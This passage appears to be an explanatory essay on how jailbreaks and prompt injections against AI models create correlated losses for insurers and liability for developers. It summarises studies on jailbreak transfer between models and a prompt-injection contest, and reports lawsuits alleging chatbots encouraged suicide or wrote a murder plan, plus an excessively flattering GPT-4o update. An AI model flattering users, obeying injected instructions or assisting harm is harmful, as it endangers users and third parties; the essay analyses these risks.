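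Selling more policies reduces the capital an insurer needs per company only if losses are independent. With 100,000 companies instead of 1,000, that capital falls from $9,000 to about $810 per company, because average losses vary less. If one event hits every company, the insurer needs $990,000 per company however many it insures. This is why Leung and colleagues conclude that a failure at a major model provider breaks two of their conditions for an insurable risk. The losses aren't independent, and customers wouldn't pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case.

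### How many customers share a developer

The three largest developers' market share has grown since Trout and colleagues used a figure of over 80%. In Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), published in November, Anthropic has 55% of what businesses spend on access to models for their own software, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Together they have 95%, up from 88% a year earlier. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Its report draws on a September survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers, according to the Chinese news article *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026).

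The shift towards one developer matters more to an insurer than the rise in the total. If an insurer's customers chose developers in proportion to this spending, two customers picked at random would share a developer about 41% of the time (0.55² + 0.31² + 0.09²), compared with about 28% a year earlier.

Other measures show a different leader and less concentration. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports on 162 enterprises that named their main platform for building agents. OpenAI was the main platform for 33%, Google for 24% and Anthropic for 11%, about two thirds in total. Spending also understates the use of cheap open models, which account for 4% of spending in Menlo's figures but 19% of usage. An insurer would therefore do better to ask its own customers which models they run.

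Many companies use more than one developer. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* cites a panel of about 1,000 companies in which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% must have used both. Trout and colleagues note that most application developers keep a second provider's model ready as a backup. A backup works well for an outage but does much less for a jailbreak, because the attacker may already have the data by the time the company notices and switches models. A company that runs one product on each model is exposed to jailbreaks of both.

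### How far one attack carries

A developer's customers are a shared risk only to the extent that the same attack works on their products. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same jailbreaks work on small models trained on the same data. For each of 25 sets of training data, they took three base models trained separately from different random starting points. They gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which made 150 models. They tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on every model and compared how often each prompt got past a refusal.

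Two models made from the same base model failed on almost exactly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 (1 would be a perfect match). When the base models were trained separately, the correlation was 0.811 with the same data and 0.779 with different data. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs that shared only the data.

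The 27% shouldn't reassure an insurer much, because an attack doesn't have to be the best one available to cause a loss. When Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model trained on different data, the prompts succeeded about 92% as often. However, all 150 models had the same safety training and the largest had only about a billion parameters, so rival developers' leading models probably have less in common. The result for a shared base model seems more likely to hold for commercial products. An insurer should probably treat several companies' adapted versions of one model as nearly the same risk until it has evidence that their other safeguards differ.

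*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models. Some attack strategies carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios and to models from several developers. This result may have been inflated because contestants could adapt what had worked on one model for use against another, although real attackers can do the same.

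The researchers also published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, but not on any of the closed models. They may have chosen these attacks because releasing them was safe, so the 95 don't show how often attacks on open models also work on others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier contest, describes most attacks as tailored to one model and one task, but a significant minority as working more widely after minimal changes. That minority matters most to an insurer, because one attack that works everywhere can cost more than hundreds that each work once.

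### What limits the spread

Even a jailbreak that works on every copy of a model won't cause a loss at every company. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policyholders, 550 of which use the same model. Only 220 of those let it do anything that could lead to a $1 million loss. Their added filters stop the attack at half of these, leaving 110. Each day, attackers reach 5% of the companies they haven't yet hit.

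If the developer fixes the weakness after four days, about 20 companies lose $1 million each, for a total of $20 million. If the fix takes 30 days, about 86 companies do, for a total of $86 million. Without any of these limits, all 550 companies could have had that loss, for a total of $550 million. These numbers are invented, but they show why an insurer needs to know what each customer's agent can do and how fast the developer responds, as well as which model the customer uses.

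Filters can be a shared weakness. If all 220 companies had bought the same filter, a given attack would get past it everywhere or nowhere. With even odds, the four-day loss would be either about $41 million or nothing. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs enough capital to cover the $41 million loss.

Developers can most easily fix a model quickly when customers reach it through the developer's own servers. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and withdrew it a week later. Both the flaw and the correction could reach many products at once. The developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies that companies have already downloaded, so an old jailbreak may keep working for as long as those copies stay in use.

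Trout and colleagues know of no attack of this kind that has caused a major loss. Researchers have found flaws that could have caused one, including a flaw that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could leak customer data. The clearest shared event so far came in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a reported jailbreak. Every customer lost access to the models at the same time, though the event involved no attack on customers.

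Courts could also cause a shared loss. If an appeals court ruled that companies must compensate customers whenever someone jailbreaks an agent into leaking their data, claims could rise across an insurer's whole portfolio, even among companies that use different models. Trout and colleagues point out that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

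### Excluding the developer's failures

Trout and colleagues advise excluding upstream failures for now, which would spare insurers much of this risk. The exclusion might name outages, defects in the underlying model, or false statements that originate in it. But it is difficult to decide whether the model caused a particular loss.

If the insurer blamed the developer's model for the passport leak, the travel company could argue that the exclusion does not apply because its own carelessness in letting the agent read passport details caused the loss. Insurance Business describes the same dispute from the developer's side, with the developer answering a complaint by saying the customer set up the agent wrongly or gave it too much access.

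Trout and colleagues suggest how an investigator might separate the causes. The investigator could run the same messages through the model without the company's surrounding software to see whether it still fails. They could also look at any extra training data the company used, the documents the agent retrieved, and whether the company's instructions pushed the model towards the error. These checks require a record of what the agent read, what it did and which version of the model was running.

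Such tests can still be inconclusive. A model's answers vary, so the investigator may have to repeat the attack many times, and the developer may have retired the version involved in the loss. If the attack was a prompt injection, the web page that carried it may have changed. The bare model may also fail the test in a way that would have been harmless without the permissions the company gave it, in which case both the developer and the company contributed to the loss.

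US courts generally require the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies. An insurer could therefore find it harder to refuse a claim from a company that kept poor logs than from one that kept good logs, unless the policy made logging a condition of cover. A sensible insurer would include that condition. But many claims will be too small to justify investigating whether the exclusion applies, and in those cases the two sides may mostly use it as a bargaining point.

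### When many losses count as one

An aggregation clause defines when an insurer may treat several losses as one event. This matters because policies often apply the retention and a limit to each event. Suppose attackers use one jailbreak to cause ten separate leaks at the travel company. Its policy has a $50,000 retention and a $1 million limit per event, and a $5 million annual limit.

| Size of the ten leaks | Insurer pays if they are one event | Insurer pays if they are ten events |
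|---|---|---|
| $40,000 each | $350,000 | $0 |
| $400,000 each | $1 million | $3.5 million |

The company would want the leaks counted as one event if they were small and as ten if they were large, and the insurer would want the reverse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two.

Trout and colleagues note that the traditional tests for grouping losses, such as whether they happened close together in time and place, don't work well for digital losses. They suggest that policies name the factor that unites a group of losses. For jailbreaks, that factor could be the attacker, the model version or the underlying weakness, and each would group the losses differently. If the developer blocks a jailbreak and someone gets through the next day by rewording it, the attacker may be new but the weakness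 is arguably the same.

Insurers face the same question when they claim on their own insurance, called reinsurance. Suppose one jailbreak leads to 200 claims of $1 million each, and the insurer's reinsurance covers up to $150 million of losses above the first $50 million from a single event. If the claims count as one event, the insurer bears $50 million. If they count as 200 events, none reaches $50 million, and the insurer bears all $200 million.

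### Limits, scenarios and reinsurance

The simplest way for an insurer to contain a shared loss is to promise less to each customer. If the insurer of the 1,000 companies paid at most $250,000 to each, its worst year would cost $250 million instead of $1 billion, and each company would bear the remaining $750,000 of its loss. Trout and colleagues call exclusions and low limits blunt but effective, and say insurers currently use them to manage accumulation risk from AI. They estimate that current limits are between a hundredth and a tenth of what the largest deployments will need.

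A low limit on an AI policy doesn't cap what the same insurer might owe under its other policies. Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that don't mention AI. If an insurer sold the travel company $1 million of AI cover and $5 million of cyber cover, a single jailbreak might trigger both.

Insurers can look for customers exposed to the same jailbreak by working through a hypothetical disaster, as Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have done for cyber attacks. The insurer would list its customers by model, permissions and filters, then estimate the loss if the developer took four days or 30 days to fix the weakness. Insurers can also use these exercises to examine events too rare for the one-in-200-year capital standard. If a shared event had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year, an insurer could meet the standard while holding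 almost no capital for it.

Trout and colleagues want risk modellers to produce such scenarios for AI, with estimates of losses in a 1-in-100 or 1-in-250 year. But the basic data are missing. They say nobody systematically tracks what percentage of deployed agents depend on the same three model providers.

Reinsurers normally manage disaster risk by spreading it around the world. A hurricane in Florida doesn't damage buildings in Japan, so a reinsurer can cover both places with less capital than two local insurers would need. But a popular AI model may run in both places, and a jailbreak that works in one will probably work in the other. Leung and colleagues add that a hurricane, unlike a model failure, has an external cause and a measurable strength. They found no product that covered losses accumulating across many insurers' customers. Reinsurers could accept the risk with an explicit limit,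 or exclude it and require insurers to buy separate cover, which may not be available.

### Who could fund the largest losses

Several proposals would bring in money from outside ordinary insurance. All of them have precedents in other industries, but none yet exists for AI.

| Source of money | Where it exists | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual owned by developers | Nuclear power | Few members, which one weakness might affect together |
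| Pool owned by deployers | Member-owned liability insurers | Members may all use the same model |
| Catastrophe bonds | Natural disasters, and a little of the cyber market | No agreed trigger |
| Government backstop | Nuclear accidents and terrorism in the US | Political support and moral hazard |

Trout and colleagues propose a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, through which the leading AI developers would insure each other against catastrophes, as US nuclear operators do through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance per year of a $10 billion loss. To survive all but one year in 200, each would need $10 billion on its own, or $50 billion in total. If their losses were independent, the chance of two or more in the same year would be only about 0.4%, so a shared $10 billion would be enough. If one attack worked on all five companies' models,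 they would again need $50 billion.

Members of a developers' mutual would also have a reason to police each other, since each would pay for the others' mistakes. They understand the technology better than any outside insurer, though as rivals they may not want to show each other their weaknesses. The mutual would cover only losses that developers owe, and under the standard contracts they would not owe most of the travel company's loss.

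Leung and colleagues think a pool owned by businesses that use AI is the more likely next step. Its members would pay routine losses themselves and buy reinsurance for large ones. They think this would work best in an industry whose members use AI in similar ways, because they could agree on rules and prices. But that similarity is also a weakness, because one jailbreak could work against every company that uses the same model for the same job.

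In a catastrophe bond, investors put up money in advance and receive a high rate of interest. If a defined disaster happens, the insurer keeps some or all of the money to pay claims. A $100 million bond that paid 8% above the safe rate would cost the insurer $8 million a year. With a 2% annual chance of a total loss, investors would lose an average of $2 million a year. The insurer would pay that much because the bond market has far more money than the insurance industry. But these bonds provide only about 0.5% of the capacity in the cyber insurance market, according to Trout and colleagues.

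For AI, the two sides would first have to agree on a trigger. Leung and colleagues list an outage, a model's suspension and total claims reaching a set level as possibilities. A bond that paid out when a developer suspended a model might have paid after the Fable 5 shutdown, even though the jailbreak involved had exposed only minor flaws. It would pay nothing if attackers quietly used a jailbreak to steal data from thousands of companies while the model stayed online. A trigger based on claims would follow losses more closely, but investors would have to wait for insurers to settle those claims. Investors would also know much less about a model's weaknesses than its developer does, and would probably charge for that.

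Governments can cover losses too large for any of these arrangements. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry shares the next $13 billion or so, and the government backs both. After the September 2001 attacks, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which delayed building projects and grounded airlines. The federal government then created a backstop that brought insurers back. Trout and colleagues prefer the nuclear model because the industry pays a large share before the government does. They describe the terrorism programme as a plain subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged moral hazard.

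A government backstop is harder to justify for the jailbreaks that worry most businesses. If one jailbreak cost 10,000 companies $1 million each, the total would be $10 billion. Trout and colleagues think private markets could absorb a catastrophe in the low tens of billions, though with some strain. They argue for public money to cover much larger disasters, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or a biological attack. Leung and colleagues expect a backstop to be the last of these arrangements to appear, because no shared AI loss has yet been bad enough to force governments and insurers to agree on one.

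## How much of the cost reaches the developer

A more robust model helps its developer avoid liability and win or keep revenue, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a developer has 10,000 customers like the travel company, and halving the attack success rate would save each of them $31,200 a year in premiums, or $312 million in total. If the developer captures 5% of this, it gains $15.6 million a year. It would then spend $10 million a year on the improvement, but not $50 million, even though its customers would save more than six times the $50 million.

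The 5% is invented. The true share depends on how much jailbreaks cost the developer through lost sales, contract claims, lawsuits, regulation and higher premiums for its own insurance.

### Sales won and lost

A developer can profit from robustness if customers switch developers to get it. The travel company pays $200,000 a year for its model. If half of that is profit and the company moves to a more robust rival to save $31,200, the rival gains $100,000. A developer could earn the whole $15.6 million by keeping 156 customers who would otherwise have left, or 1.6% of its customers. If robustness kept 3,120 customers, the developer would gain as much as all its customers save.

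The incentive depends on how many customers notice a difference in robustness and act on it, and customers also care about price and ability. In June 2026 Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). In the prospectus for its November 2026 share sale, Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models and that customers can cut their usage fairly quickly, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. A developer can therefore lose business quickly over a late release as well as a serious jailbreak.

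EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic may delay, restrict or cancel a release that needs more safety testing, and that the company warned this could hurt its competitive position. The developer with 10,000 customers earns about $167 million in revenue a month. If a month's delay sent 10% of that revenue to a rival, it would lose $8.3 million in profit, more than half of what it gains in a year by halving the attack success rate.

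### Contract claims and subrogation

Contracts return very little of the cost to the developer. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 customers each have a $3 million leak in a year, for a total of $150 million. If five of them prove that the developer broke its contract, and each recovers the full cap of $200,000, the developer pays $1 million, or 0.7% of the losses. Halving the number of leaks would save the developer about $500,000.

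*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities. The uncapped promise to customers in Anthropic's published terms covers intellectual property, so it gives the company a strong reason to stop its models from copying books but little reason to stop them from leaking passports. Some customers may get more protection. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections. Those customers would be worried about the dispute rather than jailbreaks, but they could use the same negotiation to ask for a promise to fix reported jailbreaks.

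A court might also refuse to enforce a cap. Anthropic warned investors of large, unpredictable claims over harm by AI agents and of uncertainty about its contract protections, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Caps often fail when the seller was grossly negligent. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, and Delta Air Lines sued the firm for about $500 million in losses. CrowdStrike argued that its contract limited its liability to a small fraction of that, but in 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a gross negligence claim. A developer that ignored a reported jailbreak for months might face a similar claim.

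An insurer that has paid a customer's claim can try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, a right called subrogation. In principle, subrogation could pass the cost of jailbreaks back to developers even if customers never sue. Insurers have begun to use it against technology companies. In 2025, ACE American, part of Chubb, sued two vendors to recover $500,000 it had paid a staffing company after a ransomware attack.

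The insurer acquires only the rights its policyholder had. If the travel company's insurer pays $2.45 million for the passport leak and then pursues the developer, it can recover at most $200,000 because of the cap. It must prove the same breach of contract, probably in the same private arbitration. It may not even keep the $200,000, because many US states let a policyholder recover its own uninsured losses first unless the policy provides otherwise. Some policies also let the policyholder waive, before any loss occurs, the insurer's right to sue, and a developer could make that waiver a condition of sale.

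Unlike a single customer, an insurer can use the same evidence to recover many losses. Suppose it would cost $2 million to prove that a developer had failed to fix a known jailbreak, with a 30% chance of success. No customer would spend that to recover $200,000. But an insurer that had paid 100 customers $200,000 each for leaks caused by the same jailbreak could recover up to $20 million, so its average recovery would be up to $6 million. It might still have to bring a separate arbitration for each customer.

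The liability caps in a developer's terms don't bind people who never agreed to them. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to break into a factory's computers, the factory's insurer can sue the developer without being limited by the caps. The insurer would still have to show that the developer owed the factory a duty of care and that the jailbreak caused the break-in. US courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

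### The misuse defence

People injured by a model's output can sue its developer directly. The developer's natural defence is that the user broke the terms of use or got round the safeguards, as OpenAI argued in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents claimed that OpenAI had designed the product defectively and failed to warn of its dangers.

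In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing the death and blamed any harm at least partly on Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Its terms prohibited minors from using the product without a parent's consent, and prohibited anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. Under the terms, users also relied on its output at their own risk. OpenAI added that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act.

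The answer combines several arguments, and they have different strengths in a jailbreak case.

| Argument | If the injured person was the user | If the injured person was an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| The terms prohibited this use | May help, if the user validly accepted the terms | Weak, because the outsider accepted nothing |
| The misuse was unforeseeable | Weak, if the developer knew that such misuse happened | Equally weak |
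| Somebody else shares the blame | May reduce the award by the user's share of the fault | May reduce the award by the attacker's share, depending on state law |
| The developer had no duty to prevent the harm | Depends on the relationship between them | Stronger, because the developer had no dealings with the victim |

The developer's share of the cost depends most on whether it could have foreseen the misuse. In California, where the Raine case is being heard, misuse excuses a manufacturer completely only if it was the sole cause of the harm and so extraordinary that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have expected it. Developers would have trouble arguing that jailbreaks meet this test. OpenAI calls them "an endemic issue", and Anthropic told investors that people might circumvent its safeguards, according to EconoTimes. A lawyer could quote either statement to a jury. The developer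 could answer that it expected jailbreaks in general but not this crime, or that it had taken every reasonable precaution. The second answer would be more convincing from a developer with strong safeguards, which would give developers a legal reason to invest in robustness.

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault.

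Courts have begun to decide whether such cases can go ahead. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that she could pursue product liability claims over the app's design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company was liable.

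The same issues have returned in cases where the victims never used the chatbot. A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). OpenAI has also relied on the First Amendment in litigation over the shooting, and a victim's widow has asked the court to reject that defence (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If courts find that developers have no duty to such victims, developers won't owe them damages, even if their models are easy to jailbreak.

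In October 2026, the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. A November suit alleges that ChatGPT wrote a North Carolina woman a plan to murder her husband, and that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). Most of these plaintiffs complain that a model was too willing to go along with a user, which is different from a user defeating strong safeguards. Evidence that would hurt a developer's defense in one of these suits might therefore help it win a jailbreak case.

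Even a successful lawsuit may not leave the cost with the developer. Suppose strangers lose $1 million to fake airline notices written by the travel company's jailbroken agent. A jury assigns 80% of the blame to the fraudster, who can't be found, 15% to the travel company and 5% to the developer. The developer owes $50,000 in a state where each defendant pays only its own share, but might owe the full $1 million in a state where any defendant can be made to pay for all of it. Under terms like Anthropic's, it could ask the travel company to reimburse either sum, and would bear the loss only if the travel company couldn't pay or had a valid objection. When people jailbreak a consumer product such as ChatGPT, there is no deployer to reimburse the developer, so lawsuits should affect the developer more.

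### The EU's product liability law

The EU has revised its Product Liability Directive to make clear that software, including AI, is a product. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, so a claimant could sue both a model's developer and the deployer that built the model into an app.

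Several provisions would weaken the misuse defence. A court must consider reasonably foreseeable uses when it decides whether a product is defective. A third party's contribution to the damage, such as a hacker's, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, although the victim's own fault can. The manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability towards the injured person. It can also be liable for failing to supply a security update within its control, a duty similar to the contractual promise to fix reported jailbreaks, which few developers offer. If a case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove, the court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage.

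A developer would still have defences. It isn't liable if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so it might escape liability for an entirely new kind of jailbreak. A product also isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a claimant couldn't win just by showing that GPT-6 Astra is harder to jailbreak than the model that caused the damage. Models already on the market generally stay under the old rules unless their makers substantially modify them.

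The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to personal property, and the destruction or corruption of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy, and businesses can't claim under it. None of the travel company's three events would qualify, because the forbidden refund is a business's loss, the passport leak is a breach of privacy, and the victims of the fake notices lose only money. A family whose photographs were erased by a jailbroken agent would have a stronger claim. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over other kinds of harm from AI.

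### US bills and fines

In the US, members of Congress have proposed both increasing and reducing developers' liability. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news outlet Transformer. Its effect on jailbreaks would depend on whose intentions count. A jailbroken model that writes fake airline notices does what its user intends, but not what its developer intends. Obeying a prompt injection is more clearly an unintended action, since neither the developer nor the user wants the model to follow the hidden instructions.

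The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. It would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit developers' liability, which could include liability caps. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, if the developers publish certain information about those models. A developer could qualify for that protection without making its model harder to jailbreak.

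Developers can also bear the cost through fines. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes) and $16.8 billion in the third quarter (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The maximum fine based on those nine months alone would be about $990 million. Safeguards that lowered the yearly chance of such a fine by one percentage point would be worth about $10 million a year to Anthropic. A successful jailbreak is not in itself a violation, so the Commission would have to show that the developer had failed in a duty, such as testing a powerful model against attacks or reducing serious risks.

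California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A fine of that size is too small to influence a company as large as Anthropic unless the violation also damages its reputation.

The most expensive known government response to a jailbreak was a suspension rather than a fine. In June 2026, Anthropic had to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and lost 19 days of sales of both. For the developer with 10,000 customers, the same interruption would cost about $104 million in revenue, or $52 million in profit. Making its models robust enough to cut the annual chance of a suspension from 10% to 5% would be worth $2.6 million a year in expected profit. But Fable 5 already had unusually strong safeguards. If a government suspends models regardless of how robust they are, developers can't do much to avoid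 the penalty by making them more robust.

### The insurance developers carry

Insurers could charge developers with weak safeguards more for their own liability cover, but developers seem to have little of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, far less than it might need for lawsuits worth billions. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the Financial Times' sources disagreed about the amount. Even $300 million would have covered only a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement that year.

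The shortage came from insurers' fear that one failure could lead to many claims at once. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the broker Aon, said the industry did not yet have enough capacity for model providers and couldn't afford a provider's mistake that became a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" (Stocktwits' *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*).

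OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, or creating a captive (an insurance company it would own). According to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, OpenAI told reporters it had insurance and was evaluating other structures, but had no captive at that point. Anthropic was using some of its own money for the copyright settlement.

A year later, Anthropic told investors that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Nolan quotes a broader warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Companies list almost every conceivable problem in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so these warnings don't show that a large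 uninsured loss is likely. But according to Sellers, Anthropic also disclosed that its insurance hadn't fully paid for the copyright settlement, which left the company to pay the rest, and that D&O cover was becoming more expensive.

Lack of outside insurance has mixed effects on model robustness. A developer that pays its own claims keeps the full benefit of avoiding them, without the moral hazard that insurance can create. The same is true if it uses a captive, which is an insurer it owns. But no outside insurer checks its safeguards. Even if the developer did buy $300 million of outside cover, the premium would be too small to change much. If the cover cost $15 million a year and an insurer offered 20% off for a more robust model, the developer would save $3 million a year.

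### Whether a developer could pay

A company is judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages a court could order. It then has too little reason to prevent the largest losses, because it can't lose more than it has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this among the distortions that can lead companies to take too little care. AIUC, where Trout works, did not fund the research.

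Anthropic was close to this position in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* reports that a copyright suit by authors could have cost the company as much as $1 trillion, when investors valued it at $183 billion. It could have paid at most 18% of that. Anthropic said it felt "inordinate pressure" to settle. The threat of ruin clearly influenced it, so a company can take a lawsuit seriously even if it could never pay the full amount.

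Anthropic is now much richer. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand before its share sale. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the company and some existing shareholders then sold $81.3 billion of shares, which closed 17% above the offer price on the first day. The Associated Press put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion. The table compares these resources with some possible damages. Only the copyright figure comes from a real case.

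| Event | Damages | Compared with $131 billion on hand | Compared with $1.75 trillion market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passport leak | $3 million | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| One jailbreak that causes a $3 million leak at 10,000 customers | $30 billion | 23% | 1.7% |
| The maximum in the 2025 copyright case | $1 trillion | 7.6 times | 57% |
| A catastrophe, such as a severe pandemic | $10 trillion | 76 times | 5.7 times |

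Anthropic can pay for the losses that worry most businesses. Contracts and the law protect it from these losses, not a shortage of money. The comparison with market value overstates what Anthropic could pay, because the share price would collapse after a judgment of that size and the company couldn't sell new shares at the old price. Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, according to Mowshowitz. If it went bankrupt, suppliers with unpaid contracts might compete with victims for its money.

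In a catastrophe, however, a developer can lose no more than its own value, even if it is legally liable for all the harm. Suppose that better safeguards would reduce the annual chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 0.02% to 0.01%, preventing an average of $1 billion of harm a year. The safeguards would be worth only $175 million a year to a developer valued at $1.75 trillion, and $100,000 a year to a startup valued at $1 billion with an equally dangerous model. Trout adds that a company may take less care if it expects the government to rescue it, because a bailout also limits what it can lose.

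### What developers say they are paying for

Developers explain their work on jailbreaks mainly as a matter of safety. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists jailbreak testing among the ways the company may assess catastrophic and other risks, in connection with commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This duty allows the directors to spend more on safety than would maximise profit, but doesn't specify an amount.

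Developers' spending partly supports this explanation. The UK AI Security Institute found that developers defend most heavily against biological misuse, which few business customers would pay to prevent. In early 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that filters against jailbreaks aimed at chemical, biological and other weapons increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. If computing costs $100,000 per customer a year, the filters would cost the developer with 10,000 customers $237 million a year, about 15 times what it gains by halving the attack success rate. Anthropic later reported a version that added only about 1%, which would cost $10 million. Developers may therefore spend heavily on a defence while it is expensive, but it is much easier for them to continue once it becomes cheaper.

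FAR.AI found Claude Fable 5 much harder to jailbreak than Grok 4.5. Liability and regulation can't explain the difference, because both models' developers are American and face broadly the same courts and regulators. It must come mostly from the developers' own policies, customers or technical skill.

Sales also give developers a reason to reduce the risks their customers face. Prompt injection threatens the businesses that pay for agents, so a developer can expect to recover some of what it spends on resisting it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish results on prompt injection, and Microsoft introduced its copyright promise partly to reassure customers. Work done for a developer's safety policies can also help sales, since a method that makes a model better at following its developer's rules may also make it better at following a deployer's.

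Competition could weaken developers' motive to invest in safety. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures, Mills reports. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps to make the company look normal. Trout argues that a race for market share distorts research budgets, and that developers underinvest in safety research because it has large upfront costs and its results help competitors. If one developer spends $50 million discovering a better defence and publishes it, its rivals can use it for much less, so the developer makes the public safer but gains no lasting advantage in sales.

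### Harm to outsiders

Customers have a reason to pay for robustness only when they might bear the loss. Trout similarly distinguishes product accidents, which hurt the people who buy or use a product, from accidents that hurt others. Market pressure adds to the pressure from liability in product accidents, but it is much weaker when the victims aren't customers.

Suppose a developer can choose between two improvements that each cost $10 million a year. One saves customers $312 million, and the other prevents $312 million of harm to outsiders. If the developer captures 5% of customers' savings, the first is worth $15.6 million to it. The second wins it no customers, so its value depends on how much the outsiders would have recovered from the developer. At 1% of their losses, the improvement is worth $3.1 million, and the developer has no financial reason to make it. It breaks even only if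 outsiders would have recovered about 3.2%.

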